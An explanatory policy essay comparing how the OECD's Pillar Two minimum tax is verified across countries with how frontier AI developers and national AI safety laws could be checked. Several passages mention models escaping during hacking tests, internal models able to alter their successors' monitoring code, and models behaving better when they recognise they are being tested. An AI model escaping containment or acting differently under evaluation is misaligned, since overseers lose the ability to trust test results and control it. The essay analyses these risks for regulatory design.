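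If the exclusion does cover the incidents, regulators still have other options. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and report cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping those promises, and specify precautions such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed a problem. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations, according to Stanciuc. If they did, other laws might apply.

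A better exclusion would depend on what the researchers are testing. Lawmakers could keep the exclusion for small models and ordinary experiments. Any developer that tests a frontier model's ability to hack or help make weapons would have to secure the test and report any escape by the model. Few laboratories do such work, so the extra burden on science would be small.

### Models used only inside the company

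Developers can also use a finished model internally without releasing it, and they increasingly have such models write code and help design the next model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act probably covers much of this use. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal rules) treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A developer that connects its newest model to its internal programming tools might meet this description, even if no customer ever uses the model.

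The main counterargument rests on a second research exclusion, for models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly. A model that writes code and also helps the legal department has more than one purpose. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from product research, which it excludes only until the company puts the model into service. EU chemicals law draws a similar line, treating work to develop or improve a product as product research. By that standard, using a model to build the next commercial model would probably not count as purely scientific.

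Pistillo also points out that it would be odd for the Act to exclude general-purpose models that companies use internally, because it could still apply to a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not to its most capable ones. Whether the Act excludes these models remains unsettled, since it does not define scientific research and no court has decided what the term means here.

Excluding internal use would exempt some of the riskiest cases from safety rules. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Such a model may have wide access to the company's systems, including the code for training and monitoring its successors. If it behaves badly there, the developer could pass the fault on to later models before any outsider has tested the original.

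Rules for internal use can reasonably be lighter in some respects. A few hundred employees are less likely than millions of customers to include someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so a developer may not need the same filters on the model's answers. But protection against theft and loss of control matters at least as much during internal use as after release. California's law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, even if they never intend to sell the model.

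## Checking that countries and companies comply

A 15% minimum tax has little effect if a company can misreport its profit, or if a country can pass the tax into law and then quietly refund the money. Under Pillar Two, tax authorities check the companies, and members of the Inclusive Framework check one another's laws. Governments do much less to check AI companies' safety practices or one another's AI safety laws.

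### One return for many countries

Every group covered by Pillar Two fills in a standard form, the GloBE Information Return (GloBE is the official name of the rules). A general section describes the group's structure and summarises its results, and further sections give the calculation for each country. Each subsidiary would normally have to file the form with its own tax authority, but an exchange agreement the OECD published in January 2025 lets a group file once, usually in the parent company's country. That country's tax authority then passes the relevant parts on to the other authorities.

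Each tax authority receives only the parts it needs. The table shows how this applies to the group with a €100 million profit in country H, a parent in country P and subsidiaries in A and B.

| Tax authority | What it receives |
|---|---|
| P, if it has the income inclusion rule | The general section and the sections on every country |
| A and B, if P has no such rule and they could tax the profit in H | The general section and the section on H |
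| A and B, if P's rule takes priority | The general section, but not the section on H |
| H, if it has only a domestic top-up tax | The general section without the summary of other countries' results, and the section on H |
| A country with none of the rules | Nothing |

A country that could tax the profit in H receives the section on H even if no top-up tax is due, because it needs the figures to confirm that none is. P's tax authority must send the information within three months of the filing deadline, or six months in the first year. If A thinks the figures are wrong, it can tell P's authority, which must get a correction from the group if it agrees. If A receives nothing, P's authority has a month to explain why.

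### The first filing season

The minimum tax covers about 8,000 multinationals, according to Bloomberg's *‘Last Mile’ of Pillar Two Compliance Challenges Multinationals* (2026). Most had to file their first returns, for 2024, by 30 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Looming Global Minimal Tax Deadlines Require Clarity and Urgency* (2026) reported that seven weeks before the deadline, many countries still lacked final forms, working websites or technical specifications.

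Some countries also could not activate their exchange links in time, so a multinational that filed in one country might have faced penalties in others through no fault of its own. In May, countries that had applied the tax since 2024 agreed to waive such penalties where their laws allowed it, according to OECD's *Global minimum tax release of a common understanding of implementing jurisdictions* (2026). Only 33 of the 38 such countries that KPMG (2026) counts signed up. HMRC, the British tax authority, said in *Global Information Return (GIR) Filing and Exchange* (2026) that it would follow the agreement if another authority passed on the return within six months of the deadline.

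Other countries moved their deadlines. Belgium's website for naming the company that files a group's return was scheduled to open on 1 July, the day after the returns were due, RegFollower reported. Belgium gave groups until 30 September to use it. France, Greece and the Netherlands announced further extensions in July, according to KPMG.

Groups that could file the standard return once still had to make many other filings. CPA Practice Advisor's *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season* (2026) describes more than 1,700 filings that groups made through one company's software in 34 countries and territories. Over 60% were notifications and local tax returns, not the standard return. KPMG's *Five lessons from pillar* adds that Spain requires a return from each company in the country, Italy separate reports for joint ventures, and Vietnam reports in Vietnamese. Some authorities'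 systems also rejected valid returns because their automatic checks were faulty. The OECD had to issue workarounds in June, which included switching off some of those checks.

International Tax Review's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) calls the deadline "farcical". Advisers and software companies have an interest in making compliance sound difficult, but the tax authorities' own extensions confirm much of what they say. The more important test is whether tax authorities can check the returns that groups filed abroad. They have had almost no chance to do so, because the first exchanges are due in December 2026, according to IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors*.

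### How a national law qualifies

Countries also need to know whether they can rely on each other's laws, since P should leave the top-up tax to H only if H's domestic top-up tax works as agreed. The OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) explains how members decide which laws are "qualified", meaning that other countries must respect their place in the order of collection.

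A country first certifies its own law and sends the OECD a summary of the main features, which the OECD shares with all members. Any member can ask questions, even one that has not adopted the tax. If nobody objects, or the country resolves the objections, the OECD adds the law to a public central record.

If the objections remain, members can refuse recognition by "consensus minus one". The country cannot block the refusal alone, but it can with the support of one other member. Without that consensus, the country's own certificate stands, although the country can expect an early full review.

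The central record opened in January 2025. By 18 May 2026 it listed 44 income inclusion rules and 50 domestic top-up taxes. Koch and colleagues count 62 domestic top-up taxes in force this year, so about a dozen were probably still waiting to be listed. A law missing from the record has not necessarily failed, because its country may not have started or finished the process.

Recognition at this stage is provisional. A full review should begin within two years of a law taking effect, and the Inclusive Framework published its method for these reviews on 11 September 2026. Reviewers will assess whether the law produces the same results as the model rules, and members will then monitor whether officials apply it properly. IBFD reports that the reviews were due to begin in the second half of 2026, but the OECD does not appear to have published any results yet. Members have done similar work before,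 including a 2025 review of country-by-country reporting that covered 142 countries and territories, according to RegFollower.

A country's law can count as qualified for years before its full review is finished. Suppose H's law takes effect in January 2025 but has a flaw that lets the group pay €2 million of top-up tax a year instead of €10 million. Once the law is on the record, a safe harbour can let P treat its own charge as zero without repeating the calculation. If the full review starts in January 2027 and ends that December, H's law counts as qualified for all three years, because a country never loses its status retrospectively. The group saves €24 million, and nobody can collect it afterwards under Pillar Two. The rule is reasonable because companies need to know in advance which taxes they owe, but it also rewards a country for hiding a flaw until the review.

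### Handing the tax back

A country can follow the model rules exactly and still cheat by giving the tax back in another form. H could collect the €10 million and then pay the group an €8 million "innovation grant". Pillar Two generally treats grants as extra profit, but that would recover only a little of the €8 million. The rules therefore deny qualified status to a top-up tax if the country provides benefits related to it, and P no longer has to hold back its own top-up tax.

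It is hard to decide when a benefit is related to the tax. Under the OECD's commentary, the answer depends on whether only groups subject to Pillar Two can get the benefit, whether the government advertises it as part of the minimum tax, and whether it appeared after the negotiations began. A grant for every company that does research would probably count as unrelated. Cheating through such a grant would cost H more, since it would also have to pay small companies from which it collects no top-up tax. But a government can help a favoured group in ways that are hard to spot, such as selling it land or electricity cheaply.

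Some governments found a subtler method that uses the rules on timing. Suppose H introduces a 15% tax and agrees beforehand that the group's software is worth €600 million, to be deducted over ten years. Each year the group deducts €60 million from its €100 million profit and pays 15% of the remaining €40 million, or €6 million. Its accounts, however, record the deduction as using up a tax asset worth €9 million (15% of €60 million). Adding that to the €6 million brings the measured rate to 15%, although the group never paid the €9 million.

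Members responded with guidance to disregard certain tax assets created by arrangements with governments, published alongside the OECD's *Global minimum tax release of compilation of qualified legislation* (2025). Under this guidance, the group's measured rate in the example falls to 6%. *QDMTT Safe Harbour*, a page on the OECD Pillars website, explains that a country whose domestic tax still counts such benefits can lose the safe harbour, so the parent's country has to do its own calculation again. Reviewers decide country by country whether the safe harbour is lost.

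### Taxing only what others would tax

H could also charge an extra 10% only when another country would otherwise collect it, which would raise revenue while keeping H's low rate for groups that can escape the minimum. A German group with €100 million in profit would pay H €15 million in total, because Germany would otherwise have taken the missing €10 million. An American group, which Germany and other countries can no longer charge the extra tax, would pay only €5 million on the same profit.

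Leaving American groups out of a domestic top-up tax endangers the tax's qualified status and could conceivably also end its treatment as an ordinary tax, according to KPMG (2026). The second risk matters because H might not seek qualified status, and could instead call the extra 10% part of its ordinary corporate tax. If the extra 10% counted as ordinary tax, the German group's rate would be 15% and Germany would have nothing to collect.

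The guidance of 11 September 2026 closes this route. It defines "explicitly conditional taxes" and confirms that they do not count towards the effective tax rate, as the OECD explains. The German group's measured rate therefore stays at about 5%. The group pays H's extra €10 million and owes Germany roughly another €10 million, bringing its total bill to about €25 million. This would give German groups a strong reason to leave H, and H a strong reason to apply the extra tax to everyone or no one.

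The word "explicitly" may leave a loophole. A country could avoid mentioning foreign taxes and set other conditions that only the same companies meet. Reviewers would then have to judge what the law does in practice, which is harder than reading its text.

### What the checks rest on

Most of this machinery existed before Pillar Two. Besides audited accounts, Pillar Two could draw on tax authorities with trained staff and legal powers to demand more information. Governments already exchanged bank account data automatically under a standard that covers more than 120 countries and territories, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The new exchange agreement relies on an older tax convention and uses the OECD's existing encrypted system for sending files, but the first filing season still went badly.

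Countries also have a financial reason to check each other's taxes closely. If P shows that H's tax is a sham, P may collect €10 million. But nobody earns a comparable sum by exposing another country's weak AI regulator.

### What regulators can see of a frontier developer

AI developers have no standard return like the one companies file under the minimum tax. In the EU, developers that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they release it. The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. In the United States, California receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the federal government gets access to some models before release.

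AI regulators get most of their information from the developer and have few independent records to check it against. A tax authority can compare a return with audited accounts, bank data and what the company told other countries. An AI regulator that receives a report of a test the model passed usually cannot tell whether the developer left out one it failed. Some reports never arrive, such as OpenAI's on the RubyGems incident. The developer may also be unaware of a problem, as when Anthropic's audits missed how badly its models could misbehave.

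Regulators could develop a few independent sources of information. Cloud providers know how much computing their customers use, and the victims of an escaped model may notice a break-in. Employees often know the most, and California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. None of this is equivalent to an audited account, but a developer would find it harder to mislead several sources at once.

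### Outside evaluators

Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models, as do government bodies in Britain and the United States. They mostly work by agreement with the developer, who decides what version they see, how long they have, and whether they can test it without its safeguards. Unlike auditors of company accounts, AI evaluators generally have no legal right of access and no published standards to follow.

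The law is starting to change this. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The EU's code of practice already asks developers to use independent evaluators, but it exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe and developers that cannot find anyone qualified. California only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic's plan to let evaluators work inside the company would let them see much more, but the plan is voluntary and the company could withdraw it.

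Safety tests can also miss problems because a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, a difficulty that tax auditors don't face when they examine a company's accounts. Evaluators therefore need to see how developers actually use their models, including records of what AI agents did inside the company, as well as run their own tests.

### The network of AI safety institutes

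The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a common forum for evaluators. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

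Members of the network have tested the same models together, including in several languages, to find out why their results differ. This helps prepare for peer review, because countries cannot judge each other's testing until they agree on what a good test looks like. But the network does not assess national laws and has no power to inspect developers or regulators, and a country faces no penalty if its institute does poor work.

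The institutes also differ greatly in money and skill, and several depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. To have the network review regulators, members would have to give it that task, protect its staff from political pressure, and either bring in China or find another way to check Chinese developers.

### Verifying compliance across borders

The international oversight that Trager and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues propose depends on the host country letting the inspectors in.

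In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more technical method for detecting large training runs. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against those records, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. Governments would also track who owned the chips.

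Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 30 chips at random would include at least one of the 1,000 about 96% of the time. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, and only if the developer cannot tamper with the records. Because chip inspections would show how much training took place but little about how carefully the developer tested the result, they are better suited to enforcing a limit on computing than a duty to take precautions.

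### Laws that exist only on paper

No AI agreement yet has a peer review like Pillar Two's, so we can only judge how well one would detect cheating by considering how each kind of cheating works. Suppose several countries agree on model rules for AI safety and recognise each other's laws. Country H could copy the rules and hire nobody to enforce them. Reviewers who read only the law would approve it. They could easily find the problem by asking how many technical staff the regulator employs, how many models it examined last year, and whether it ever delayed a release. They should also ask to see the work behind a few decisions, because a well-staffed regulator could still approve everything.

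A secret waiver is harder to find. H could privately tell its leading developer that it need not secure its hacking tests, while enforcing the law against everyone else. If the regulator supervises 20 models and reviewers choose 5 at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the one with the waiver. Starting with the most capable models would improve their chances, but H could still show them records that appear to comply. Evidence would more likely come from an employee, a serious incident, or foreign evaluators who repeat the tests and get a different result.

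H could also copy the conditional tax by enforcing its safety law only for models that its developers sell in countries that would otherwise block them. Models sold only at home or used only internally would escape enforcement. Members could respond as they did in tax, by refusing to recognise a law whose duties depend on whether another country would act. Reviewers could spot such a condition in the text of a law, but would need enforcement records to find an informal one.

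Pillar Two's provisional recognition would work poorly for AI, because changing a country's status later would not undo the harm from a dangerous model. Members could instead withhold recognition until reviewers have visited the country's regulator. This would be slow for 147 countries, but most frontier developers are in only two, so reviewers could begin there. Other countries would be most afraid to criticise those two, and under a rule of consensus minus one, either could block a finding against it with the support of one other member.

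### What countries can share

Tax authorities can exchange returns because a leak does limited damage. It may hurt the company, but competitors cannot do much with last year's tax calculation. If a country fails to keep returns confidential, others can immediately stop sending it information, and the agreement provides for telling its partners about the breach.

Cutting off a careless partner is of little use once someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief can run the model and remove its safeguards. Test results can be dangerous too. If an institute discovers which questions make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, sending the full results to 40 governments would make those questions more likely to leak.

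The tax return suggests a partial solution, since each country receives only what it needs. An AI version could give every member a general section stating which dangers the evaluators tested for, how long they had and whether the model passed. Only a few regulators with secure facilities would see the details. Evaluators could run their tests on the developer's computers, so the weights would stay there. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A regulator abroad could later use this code to confirm that the model on sale was the one that passed, without holding a copy.

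This would protect secrets but would make other countries rely on the few that see the details. It would also do little when a government refuses to share. For example, foreign reviewers would need American permission to assess the classified American test of hacking ability. Tax officials seldom face that problem, because governments do not usually treat a company's profits as a national security matter.
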